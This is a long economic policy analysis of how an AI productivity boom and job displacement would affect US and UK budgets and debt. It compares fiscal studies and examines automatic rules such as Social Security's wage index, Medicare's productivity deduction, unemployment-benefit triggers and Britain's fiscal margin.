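In 2025, CBO tested how its 30-year budget projections would change if TFP grew half a percentage point a year faster. By the end of the period, revenue as a share of GDP was only 0.14 percentage points higher, because tax receipts grow at about the same rate as the economy. The small gain comes from people moving into higher tax brackets, whose thresholds rise only with inflation, if at all.

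In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) applied the results of that test to CBO's 2026 baseline, which already includes 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth from AI in the first decade. In their first scenario, AI raises average TFP growth in nonfarm business from 1.1 to 1.6 percent a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is 5 percent above the baseline after ten years and 16 percent after thirty.

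Debt is then about 136 percent of GDP after 30 years instead of 175, which is 39 points lower but still well above today's 101 percent. Of the 39 points, 30 come from lower noninterest spending relative to GDP, only 2 from higher revenue, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

Spending falls relative to GDP because much of it doesn't respond fully to growth. A new retiree's Social Security pension is based on past wages, but after retirement it rises only with prices. CBO's test holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years. Higher incomes also leave fewer people eligible for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

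The test also assumed that growth has no effect on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, such as defence, research and transport. Dynan and colleagues found this hard to believe, so they let discretionary spending rise with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP. Even so, its share of GDP shrinks by about a quarter, from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent three decades later. Under CBO's approach it would end up at 4.0 percent.

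If a programme costs 6 percent of GDP and its budget stays the same when the economy turns out 16 percent larger, its cost falls to 5.2 percent of GDP. The projection shows a saving, though Congress has cut nothing. But the programme may have to pay higher wages to keep its staff, and a richer public may want more from it. If Congress raised the programme's budget in line with GDP, the saving would disappear.

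Congress has usually done something like that. Revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programmes other than Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Defence spending has shown none for three decades. If Congress kept all non-interest spending at its baseline share of GDP, simple subtraction suggests that only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach roughly 166 percent of GDP.

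That is probably too pessimistic. The law indexes Social Security pensions to prices, so that part of the saving would occur unless Congress voted to stop it. Some voters may also accept a smaller government in a richer country. But the saving that depends on CBO's assumptions about discretionary spending is much less secure, because Congress sets those budgets every year.

The result also depends on interest rates, which CBO expects to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth. If they didn't rise at all, debt after 30 years would be lower by a further 12 percentage points of GDP. AI could push rates above or below what CBO's rule implies. Foreign investors attracted by faster growth would hold them down, while heavy borrowing for data centres and power stations would push them up.

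### When the extra income goes to the top

In the second scenario, growth is the same but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households. Debt then falls by 49 points, 10 more than when everyone gains, because the income tax is progressive. Dynan and colleagues tax the extra income at 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for the richest fifth, instead of the 20.6 percent average for all households. The added revenue more than makes up for smaller savings on Medicaid.

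The fourth scenario is much harsher. TFP grows by an extra percentage point a year, so GDP is about 9 percent above baseline after one decade, 21 percent after two and 35 percent after three. Over the same 30 years, the unemployment rate gradually rises by 2 points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, which leaves about 6 percent fewer people in work. Extra capital makes up for the missing workers. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth, so people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, and people who lose them presumably become poorer.

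The effect on debt depends on how heavily the government taxes that capital income, which the researchers estimate in four steps:

1. New investments that only just cover their costs face a tax rate of about 10 percent. This is a rough average of CBO's estimates of 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 percent. Corporation tax takes 21 percent, and shareholders pay an effective 9 percent on the rest (1 − 0.79 × 0.91 = 0.28).
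3. If half of AI's capital income is of each kind, the average rate is 19 percent.
4. Tax evasion lowers the rate to an assumed 15 percent.

At that rate the government collects 42 percent less from each extra dollar than it would at 25.9 percent. Debt falls by 49 points of GDP, the same as in the second scenario, although productivity growth has risen by twice as much. If the extra income had gone to both workers and owners in the richest fifth, debt would have fallen by 94 points, to below today's level. The lower tax rate on capital therefore leaves debt 45 points higher, a difference larger than the whole reduction in the first scenario.

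The 15 percent rate is based largely on judgement, and each percentage point changes debt by roughly 4 points. Without the adjustment for evasion, debt would fall by about 65 points instead of 49.

The scenario also leaves out the tax that displaced workers paid on their wages. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this might not matter much, because low-wage workers already pay about as little as owners of capital, or less. That is reasonable if AI mainly replaces low-paid workers, but not if it replaces lawyers, managers and software developers. They note that concentrating income among people who save a lot could leave too little spending to keep the economy at full capacity, but they don't model this effect. They also assume no change in policy. Paying every American $15,000 a year, one response they discuss, would cost more than $5 trillion a year.

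The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that analyses US tax and spending policy, found a similar effect over a much shorter period. In its rapid-growth scenario, revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers and owners of capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year in this scenario, and that CBO projects a 2030 deficit of $2.2 trillion, about ten times the revenue gain. In a slower scenario, revenue hardly changes.

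The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to destroy the tax base. In its model, tax revenue would stay below its starting level only if the labour share fell to about 47 percent in the second year and kept falling to about 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF considers this close to implausible, and a fall that large would be extraordinary. But the starting level is the wrong comparison for a government whose spending plans already count on revenue growth. If revenue stayed flat in real terms for ten years, it would end up about a sixth lower than in a baseline where it grows by 1.8 percent a year.

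### When workers lose their jobs

The third scenario in Dynan and colleagues adds job losses to the second. Unemployment is 1 point higher and participation 1 point lower, so about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any one time. By comparison, competition from China eliminated roughly 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Yet debt still falls by 49 points, because the researchers assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. They also leave out the extra welfare spending. If GDP fell with employment, debt would fall by less.

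An earlier Yale simulation was designed to estimate how much less. It raised productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade, in a deliberately simple model of the economy. The results below are for 2035 and come from Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

| Yale scenario | Debt in 2035 (percent of GDP) |
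|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100 |
| Surge, people leave the labour force, support of $5,500 a year each | 108 |
| Surge, people leave the labour force, support of $42,000 a year each | 112 |

The lower support figure is about what unemployment benefits cost now, and the higher one is the average value of retirement benefits. Adding $36,500 a year per person raises debt by only 4 points, so the first $5,500 probably adds less than 1 point. Most of the 12-point difference between full employment and generous support must therefore come from people no longer working and paying tax.

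Angelo (2026) reported the study in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, with a headline claiming that this would happen only if Washington abandoned displaced workers. The figures don't quite support that. Debt keeps rising even with minimal help for those workers, and it levels off only if they find new jobs.

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, studied a more direct threat to revenue. They considered two cases, one where AI replaces all human labour and one where it displaces 10 percent of workers. For each, they varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI at about what it costs to run.

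If AI companies are monopolies, most of the wages that employers save become business profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax rates on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, competition could drive prices down until there is little profit to tax, so the government would lose much of its corporate revenue as well. Price and Suresh warn that falling prices could also shrink GDP in dollars, and tax receipts with it, even if the economy produces as much as before. They conclude that even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would be comparable to that of a recession.

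In 2024, 84 percent of federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Wenger's RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026) puts the share from taxes on labour at two-thirds, presumably because it leaves out income tax on investments.

A rough calculation from Wenger's figure shows how much the price of AI could affect federal revenue. CBO projects revenue of 17.7 percent of GDP in 2027, so by Wenger's figure, taxes on labour would bring in about 11.8 percent of GDP. If AI displaced 10 percent of workers, who earned average pay and found no new jobs, the government would lose about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $400 billion. If their wages became profits taxed at half the rate, the loss would be about $200 billion. If competition eliminated those profits, the loss would be the full $400 billion. Price and Suresh expect larger losses when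 AI replaces highly paid office workers, because those workers pay a large part of the income tax.

### Several offsets at once

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), combines these effects in a ten-year model. It simulates an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts jobs, one that improves health, and a combination of all three. In the model, a once-in-a-generation boom would cut the deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, to roughly 2 percent of GDP.

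Five side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that gain:

- People live longer and collect more in pensions and health benefits.
- Displaced workers need income support.
- Income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital.
- Interest rates rise.
- The government spends more on defence because of an AI arms race.

The first of these is easy to overlook because better health is one of the main benefits people hope for from AI. In a highly disruptive scenario, the US would have 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, according to Fortune (2026).

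Harris and colleagues found that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable. A big enough boom would outweigh the offsets, which is a good argument against dwelling on them too much. But few estimates suggest that growth alone would close the deficit. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that an optimistic case would bring in an extra $1 trillion a year by 2036, after costs. CBO projects deficits averaging about $2.4 trillion a year over the decade.

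### Three paths to 2030

The studies so far assume a number of jobs lost to AI and then calculate the effect on the budget. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead start from what AI can do and derive growth, pay and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper in September.

Their model first estimates how much AI raises productivity. It multiplies the labour share by three numbers: the share of paid work that AI could affect, how often people use AI for that work, and how much it saves each time. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work, people use it 40 percent of the time, and the saving is 0.45 (measured in logarithms, a productivity gain of about 57 percent on each task). With a labour share of 0.6:

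0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent. Acemoglu used the same approximation, with smaller inputs, to argue that AI's effects would be small. The approximation becomes unreliable for large shocks, so the researchers solve the full model, which gives 2.9 percent here.

The second part determines who gets the income. An employer still pays a worker who is helped by AI, but when AI does a task alone, the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, however small the saving. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work people are paid for, 90 percent of it without a worker, and no new kinds of work appear. Machines therefore take over 27 percent of paid work, which would lower the labour share from 60 to about 44 percent. Smaller effects raise it to 45 percent.

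The third part concerns people who have to change jobs. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else. AI affects only the first group. Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, so firms lay people off. A software engineer can look for work as an electrician or a nurse, but that search is much less effective than looking for another office job. In the extreme scenario, it is less than a quarter as effective as in normal times.

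The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. The baseline is an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work done with AI (percent) | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Part of that done without a worker (percent) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| GDP above the no-AI path (percent) | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year (percent) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
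| Labour share (percent of income) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive pay compared with the no-AI path (percent) | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other pay compared with the no-AI path (percent) | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (percent) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers (percent) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Pay shifts from office workers to builders, carers and others whose work AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare.

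The model has no tax system, but the 15 percent rate on capital income from the Dynan paper gives a rough idea of what the government could collect. The extra output is about a quarter of GDP in 2030, so taxing it at that rate would raise about 3.7 percent of GDP, well under half the cost of the transfer. Payroll tax receipts might stay near the baseline because total pay does, but income tax receipts would probably fall because the workers who gain earn less on average today than those who lose.

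These results depend heavily on two uncertain assumptions. One is how easily firms can get more capital, such as computing power. The main version assumes they can get it fairly easily. If capital is scarcer, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it, and GDP gains 21 percent instead of 32 percent.

The other is how quickly pay adjusts. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but they would earn 42 percent less than without AI. The forecast that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed therefore depends partly on how long employers take to cut pay.

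The model leaves out several things that could make matters worse. In it, laid-off workers don't cut their spending enough to cause more layoffs, and there are no financial crises. Robots don't improve, which is the main reason the researchers stop at 2030. Faster research adds little to growth, partly because new ideas don't make AI itself more capable in the model.

It may also be too optimistic about how quickly firms will use AI. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 10 percent of suitable work in mid-2026 and 60 percent in 2030, while the amount of suitable work more than triples. The researchers describe the 2030 values as assumptions.

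Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it benefits if customers and investors expect AI to change the economy quickly. The paper's estimate of how much work AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude. But the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and its modest case is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* introduces an online version of the model that lets readers try their own assumptions and so check the calculations, though the choice of 2030 values deserves the same caution as any company's view of its own market.

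### The results side by side

The debt figures in the table are changes from the baseline, in percentage points of GDP.

| Study | What changes | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's 2025 test | TFP growth up 0.5 points a year | Revenue up 0.14 percent of GDP after 30 years | Job losses, income moving to capital |
| Dynan and colleagues, first scenario | The same, with all incomes rising together | Debt down 39 after 30 years | Congress raising spending as incomes grow |
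| Second scenario | Extra income goes to the richest fifth | Debt down 49 | New redistribution |
| Third scenario | 2 percent fewer workers as well | Debt down 49 | Lost output, extra welfare spending |
| Fourth scenario | TFP growth up 1 point, 6 percent fewer workers, extra income goes to capital | Debt down 49 | Tax lost on displaced workers' wages, weak spending |
| Yale Budget Lab in May, per Axios | Productivity growth of 2.5 percent for five years | Debt in 2035 down 6 to 18 | Most detail, since the model is very simple |
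| Yale Budget Lab in July, per Axios | GDP growth of 3.3 percent, labour share falls | Revenue up $216 billion in 2030 | Higher spending on displaced workers |
| Harris and colleagues | Large productivity boom with five offsets | Deficit down about 5 points in 2036, over half of it at risk | Years after 2036 |
| Price and Suresh | AI replaces 10 percent or all of workers | Corporate taxes don't replace lost personal taxes | Cost of supporting displaced workers |
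| ITIF | Labour share falls while GDP grows | Revenue recovers unless the share falls to about 21 percent by year ten | Revenue growth already in the baseline |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does 30 percent of paid work by 2030 | GDP up 32 percent, unemployment 11.9 percent | The government budget, robots, weak spending |

Most of the fiscal studies find that growth from AI improves the budget, even after accounting for displaced workers. The RAND report is the main exception, largely because it focuses on lost wages. Price and Suresh are right that the tax base is vulnerable, but their results are harder to compare with the baseline because a technology that replaced every worker would also change how much the economy produces.

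### Why most of the shocks are mild

In CBO's test, faster productivity growth changes revenue, benefit spending and interest rates, and it shrinks existing debt relative to the economy. The other researchers had to add the effects that make AI different from an ordinary boom. They assumed a tax rate for capital income, a number of displaced workers and a cost of supporting them, and Harris and colleagues also added longer lives and an arms race. These additions cut the budget gain by more than half in some cases, but they rest on much less evidence than CBO's estimates of how tax receipts respond to growth.

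The CBO test also encourages researchers to keep the shock small. Dynan and colleagues use its percentage changes in revenue and spending, and they start their fourth scenario by doubling the result of the second. Scaling the results this way is reasonable when growth rises by half a point or a point, but much less so when it rises by 13 points. At the end of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent without AI. Under CBO's rule that interest rates rise about as much as TFP growth, the government's borrowing costs would rise by more than 6 points. The return on capital in Korinek and colleagues' model rises by less than 2 points, although they say a fuller treatment of saving could raise it substantially. On debt equal to 100 percent of GDP, the difference would eventually come to over 4 percent of GDP a year in interest.

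The long horizon also makes the shocks look larger than they are. An extra half a point of growth a year raises GDP by 16 percent over 30 years, but by only 5 percent in the first decade. In 2025, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and PwC projected much larger gains from AI, of around 10, 15 and 20 percent by 2034, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario produces twice the 16 percent gain in less than four years. Slow job losses are easier on the budget because some affected workers retire and young people choose other careers. Dynan and colleagues assume a moderate pace, and note that faster change would be more disruptive and increase the pressure on Congress to respond.

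The labour share has never fallen by 15 points in four years, so nobody can estimate from past data how a tax system would perform if it did. To simulate this, a researcher would have to join a model like Korinek and colleagues', which produces unemployment and pay but has no budget, to one like CBO's, which has a detailed budget but takes unemployment and pay as inputs. The OBR's technological displacement scenario puts higher unemployment and weaker pay into a budget forecast, but it leaves GDP unchanged, so it can't show whether the taxes from an AI boom would arrive in time to support the people it put out of work.

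## How laws and budget rules tied to the projections would respond

The simulations change the economy but mostly hold today's laws constant. Many of those laws contain formulas that would respond to an AI shock without a new vote. A policy peg is a law, budget rule or funding formula whose result depends on an economic number, such as the average wage or a forecast of tax receipts. When that number changes, it changes people's pensions, a hospital's income or the amount a finance minister can spend.

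A formula tied to measured data, such as a past year's average wage, isn't affected by forecasting errors, but the data arrive late and may no longer measure what lawmakers intended. A rule tied to a projection can respond to a change years before it happens, but if the projection is wrong, the rule stays wrong until forecasters revise it.

| Rule | Number it uses | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
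| New Social Security pensions | National average wage | Measured, two years old |
| Existing Social Security pensions | Consumer prices | Measured |
| Medicare hospital fees | Ten-year average of TFP growth | Mostly measured, latest part projected |
| Extended unemployment benefits | State unemployment rate | Measured |
| US job-training money | Expected demand for each occupation | Largely projected |
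| UK fiscal mandate | Current budget balance in 2029–30 | Projected |
| Cost estimates for US bills | CBO's baseline | Projected |

### Social Security and the year a worker turns 60

Social Security uses an index of the national average wage to restate a worker's past earnings at the wage level of the year they turned 60. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, the monthly pension at normal retirement age for someone who first becomes eligible in 2026 is 90 percent of the first $1,286 of average monthly earnings, 32 percent of earnings from there to $7,749, and 15 percent of anything above that. The same index sets the two dollar thresholds. After the worker becomes eligible, the pension rises only with consumer prices.

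Because the index scales both the earnings and the thresholds, a fall in it cuts the pension by the same percentage. A worker with average earnings of $5,000 a month gets 0.90 × 1,286 + 0.32 × 3,714, or about $2,346. If the index for the year they turned 60 had been 5 percent lower, their earnings would count as $4,750, the thresholds would be $1,222 and $7,362, and the pension would be about $2,229. They lose $117 a month for life, even if wages recover the next year, because later price increases start from the smaller pension. (Earnings after 60 count at face value, so someone who keeps working loses slightly less.)

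The loss is bigger when measured against what people expected. The Social Security Administration's *Estimates Under the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the index will rise by 4.5 percent in 2030. If it fell by 5 percent instead, people who turned 60 that year would get about 9 percent less than projected.

The index has fallen only once since it began in 1951, by 1.5 percent in 2009. People who became eligible in 2011 got pensions 1.5 percent lower than similar people who had become eligible a year earlier, according to a letter from the Social Security Administration (2020). Its chief actuary, Stephen Goss, had told Congress that lawmakers left the law alone because the cut was small and they knew a large cost-of-living increase was coming. Two senior Republicans called this misleading, and Goss conceded that nobody had known the size of the increase when the index came out.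 The Trustees had projected an increase of 1.2 percent, but it turned out to be 3.6 percent. People who had become eligible a year earlier also received it, so the gap between the two groups remained.

In 2020 the same problem threatened to return on a larger scale. The Trustees had expected the index to rise by 3.5 percent that year, but in July Goss told Congress that it might fall by 5.9 percent. AARP, which represents older Americans, reported that people born in 1960 would then get 9.1 percent less than expected for life, or $189 a month less for an average earner. One congressman estimated that 5 million people could be affected, according to NBC Connecticut. By September CBO estimated a 3.8 percent fall, and by January 2021 only 0.5 percent. Wages ultimately rose and nobody lost benefits, as the Private Enterprise Research Center's *Good News for Workers Born in 1960* (2021) explains.

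Members of both houses had introduced bills to prevent the cut. The House bill would have stopped the index used for pensions from ever falling below its level of the year before, according to Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser. If Congress had passed that provision in the summer of 2020, it would have acted on a badly wrong forecast, but the provision would have cost nothing because it pays out only when the index falls. The same bill contained a temporary 2 percent increase in benefits, which would have cost money whatever happened to wages.

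The index is total wages divided by the number of people who earned any, as the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College notes, so AI could raise or lower it depending on which jobs it eliminated. Suppose 80 workers earn $50,000 and 20 earn $150,000, so the average is $70,000. If AI eliminates ten of the well-paid jobs, the average falls to $61,100, and a nurse who turned 60 that year loses 13 percent of her pension even though her own pay never changed. If AI eliminates ten of the low-paid jobs instead, the average rises to $72,200. New pensions then rise by 3 percent while the total wages that fund them fall by 7 percent.

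Munnell (2020), in *Social Security's Average Wage Index Likely to Decline in 2020*, observed the same effect during the pandemic, when average weekly earnings rose because lower-paid workers were losing their jobs. The yearly wage index is harder to predict because someone who works for two months and then has no job counts as a full wage earner with very low pay. Layoffs can therefore lower the index in the year they happen and raise it the year after.

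Rapid wage growth would open a different gap, between new and existing pensioners, because existing pensions only keep up with prices. If AI raised real wages by 5 percent a year for five years, someone retiring at the end would get a pension 28 percent larger than that of someone with a similar career who had retired five years earlier. The older group would probably complain to Congress.

Britain's attempt to protect pensioners from both weak wages and high prices has been expensive. Under the "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent. If prices are flat while earnings fall by 5 percent one year and rise by 5.3 percent the next, earnings return to where they started but the pension is permanently 8 percent higher. The OBR calls this a ratchet, and from April 2030 the government will replace the lock with a version that removes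 the ratchet. A floor under the American index would need to avoid the same problem, or one bad year for wages could raise pension costs for decades.

### Medicare's productivity deduction

Medicare, the US health programme for people over 65, pays hospitals a set fee for each type of stay. The fees rise each year with the prices of what hospitals buy, including labour, minus a deduction for productivity. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 sets the deduction at the ten-year average of yearly growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in private nonfarm business. Congress reasoned that other firms have to become more efficient to survive, so hospitals should as well.

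Suppose hospital input prices rise by 3.2 percent a year and TFP growth jumps from 0.7 to 3 percent.

| Years after the jump | Ten-year average TFP growth (percent) | Yearly rise in hospital fees (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.20 |

After ten years, the fees are about 12 percent lower than they would have been without the jump. Input prices have risen 37 percent and fees only 13 percent. To keep breaking even, a hospital that broke even at the start would have to treat each patient with roughly 18 percent less staff time and supplies, compared with 7 percent under the old trend.

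The formula cuts hospital fees according to productivity growth in the whole economy, which would be fair if AI helped hospitals as much as it helped everyone else. But the cut would be the same if AI transformed software and law and did little for hospital care. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to provide more personal care over time, but they doubt that AI can automate all of its physical and emotional parts. Hospitals would have some protection if a boom drove up nurses' pay, because the price part of the formula would rise too. That increase would cover the higher hourly pay but not the difficulty of reducing staff hours.

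The law uses average TFP growth for the ten years ending with the payment year, so forecasters have to project the most recent part of that period. If they missed the jump, as they missed the start of the one in the 1990s, the deduction would arrive somewhat later, and it would last for years after TFP growth had slowed again.

On paper, the lower fees would save the federal government a lot of money, but Congress might block them. A 1997 formula for Medicare's doctor fees called for repeated cuts, and after allowing one in 2002, Congress blocked every later one until it repealed the formula in 2015. CBO's test of faster productivity growth leaves out the budget effect whether or not Congress allows the lower fees, because it holds Medicare spending fixed for the first ten years.

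### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan and colleagues point out that it would be useful in an AI shock because workers wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their job loss. But 26 weeks suits someone waiting for the same sort of job to come back, and a claims adjuster who has to retrain as an electrician will need longer. Payments also stop when the worker takes a new job, even if it pays badly.

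The law provides extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment is high. Under one widely used trigger, a state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of at least one of the two previous years. The comparison with earlier years makes sense for recessions because they end. If a state's rate rose from 4 to 7 percent and stayed there, the trigger would be on for about two years. In the third year, both comparison years would be at 7 percent, so the rate would have to reach 7.7 percent to qualify. The extra weeks would end even though unemployment had not fallen.

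A slower shock might never set off the trigger. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, about 6 percent fewer people are in work, but national unemployment would be only 6.2 percent, 2 percentage points above CBO's baseline. Unemployment would pass 6.5 percent in some states, but not in the average state.

States pay regular unemployment benefits from funds that they fill by taxing employers, and they borrow from the federal government when the money runs out. Employers who lay off more workers generally pay a higher tax rate afterwards. This works fairly well when firms rehire, because the funds recover between recessions. Suppose a firm replaces 30 of its 100 workers, each earning $1,000 a week, with AI. If all 30 draw benefits of $500 a week for 26 weeks, they receive $390,000. In a state that taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, the federal minimum,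 a 5.4 percent tax on the remaining 70 workers raises $26,460 a year. The firm would take almost 15 years to cover those benefits, and its yearly tax bill would shrink with each further worker it replaced.

### Training money and Oregon's projections

Most of the individual training that the federal government pays for must, by law, lead to an occupation that is "in demand". State or local boards decide which occupations qualify, using labour market data and projections. A wrong projection can therefore change which courses a laid-off worker can take for free.

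In its employment projections, Oregon adopts BLS's assumption that structural change is gradual and applies BLS's adjustments for AI to the state's industries (Cunningham 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*). The state projects 14 percent more software developers, 33 percent more data scientists, and 6 percent fewer customer service representatives in 2034 than in 2024.

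Cunningham published those figures in April 2026. In August, BLS cut its projection of national growth in software developer jobs from 15.8 to 10 percent. If Oregon's figure fell by the same proportion, the state would gain about 1,900 developer jobs over the decade instead of 3,000. Oregon updates its projections every year, so a later update should reflect the cut, but someone who started a two-year course before then would be relying on the older number.

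The errors matter because training works best when jobs are available. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that programmes produce large and lasting earnings gains when they target industries with strong local demand, screen applicants and support them during training. Other government training has a mixed record. They also cite research on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to trade, which found that its training raised earnings for most of a decade before the effect faded, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. They favour short courses that let people retrain again, which also depend less on a ten-year projection.

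### The British margin

The OBR forecasts that the UK government will meet its fiscal mandate in 2029–30 with a £15 billion margin, and puts the chance of meeting it at 56 percent. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecasts of borrowing three years ahead by an average of £18 billion before accounting for new policy, so an average revision in the wrong direction would use up the margin.

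The OBR calculates that if nominal GDP grew by 0.1 percentage points less each year from 2027–28, the current budget would be £5 billion worse in 2029–30 and £9 billion worse in 2031–32. A shortfall of 0.3 points would therefore use up the whole margin. In 2025, when errors had longer to build up before the target year, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, used a rule of thumb of £7 billion in 2029–30 for a cut of 0.1 points in productivity growth.

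The OBR's forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. If that boost did not come, and the loss showed up fully in nominal GDP from 2027–28, the government would lose £10 billion of its £15 billion margin. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the boost builds up gradually. Even if the boost did come, it might help less than this suggests. If AI makes services cheaper, real output can rise while nominal GDP, which drives tax receipts, hardly moves.

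The OBR's cut of 0.3 points to expected productivity growth has already shaped one Budget, in November 2025. The Chancellor raised taxes by £26 billion and doubled the margin to £21.7 billion, according to GB News' *Economy alert*. By the institute's rule of thumb, such a cut would cost about £21 billion. The cost was smaller because the OBR reduced its forecast of total nominal growth by only about 1 percentage point and expected that growth to bring in more tax.

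A year later, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that productivity had grown by more than 2 percent in 2025, about twice the trend the OBR had just adopted. One good year can't establish that growth would have closed the fiscal gap without the government's tax rises. Some of the improvement in older data also comes from statisticians lowering their estimates of hours worked, which raises output per hour without adding much to GDP or tax revenue.

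The timetable adds another delay. The OBR finished its main economic forecast on 8 September, using market prices from August, and published it on 28 October. The Treasury had asked for the longer gap to give ministers more time to decide. The OBR says it can reopen a forecast after a "significant and structural change", which could cover a sudden AI shock. It didn't do so this autumn when energy prices kept rising.

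### American bills and old baselines

CBO's February baseline relies on data from early December, so when Congress debates a bill in September, CBO estimates the bill's effect using economic data that are nine months old. For many tax bills this does little harm, because the estimate is the difference between projected revenue with and without the bill, and a wrong baseline shifts both. If a tax cut is worth 1 percent of everyone's income and incomes turn out 10 percent higher than projected, a cut estimated at $100 billion costs $110 billion.

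The economic projection matters much more when estimating the cost of programmes that depend on job losses. Trade Adjustment Assistance used to include wage insurance, which paid workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. If Congress offered something similar to all displaced workers, and the average recipient got $10,000 a year, the programme would cost $2 billion a year with 200,000 recipients. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario, AI puts 3 million people out of work. If all of them took new, worse-paid jobs and received the benefit, the programme would cost $30 billion a year. An estimate based on 4.2 percent unemployment would be much closer to $2 billion. Estimators can average over several outcomes, but this accounts for the risk only if they give the bad outcomes some weight.

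### Spending too early and cutting too early

An upgraded growth projection would tempt a government to spend gains that might not last. On the OBR's figures, an extra 0.3 points of nominal growth a year would improve the British current budget by £27 billion in 2031–32. If a Chancellor committed all of it to permanent spending and growth then returned to the old rate, the government would have to recover much of that sum through higher taxes or spending cuts. Congress made this mistake after the surplus projections of 2001.

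A government can also raise taxes or close training colleges to cover a forecast shortfall that AI growth then removes. People would have paid higher taxes or lost training places unnecessarily, and a closed college is hard to reopen.

Some people hope that AI will rescue Social Security's retirement fund before its reserves run out in late 2032. If taxable wages were 10 percent above the projection by then, income would cover about 85 percent of promised benefits instead of 78 percent, because payroll taxes would rise at once and most pensions would not. Closing the gap entirely would take taxable wages roughly 30 percent above the projection within six years. GDP is about that far above its projection in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but total pay hardly rises in that scenario. Fixing the fund now therefore looks unlikely to be wasted effort.

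The argument for caution is stronger with gains than with this sort of shortfall, because governments find it easier to give money away than to take it back. I would therefore treat gains from the first few years of an AI boom as temporary when writing permanent laws.

### Automatic triggers

Dynan and colleagues suggest writing some responses into law in advance. Support for displaced workers could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could begin buying shares on the public's behalf if the capital share of income passed a threshold. They argue against waiting. Much of the discussion about how to respond to Chinese competition began after the damage had set in, and if AI greatly enriched the owners of capital, those owners might be powerful enough to block a later response.

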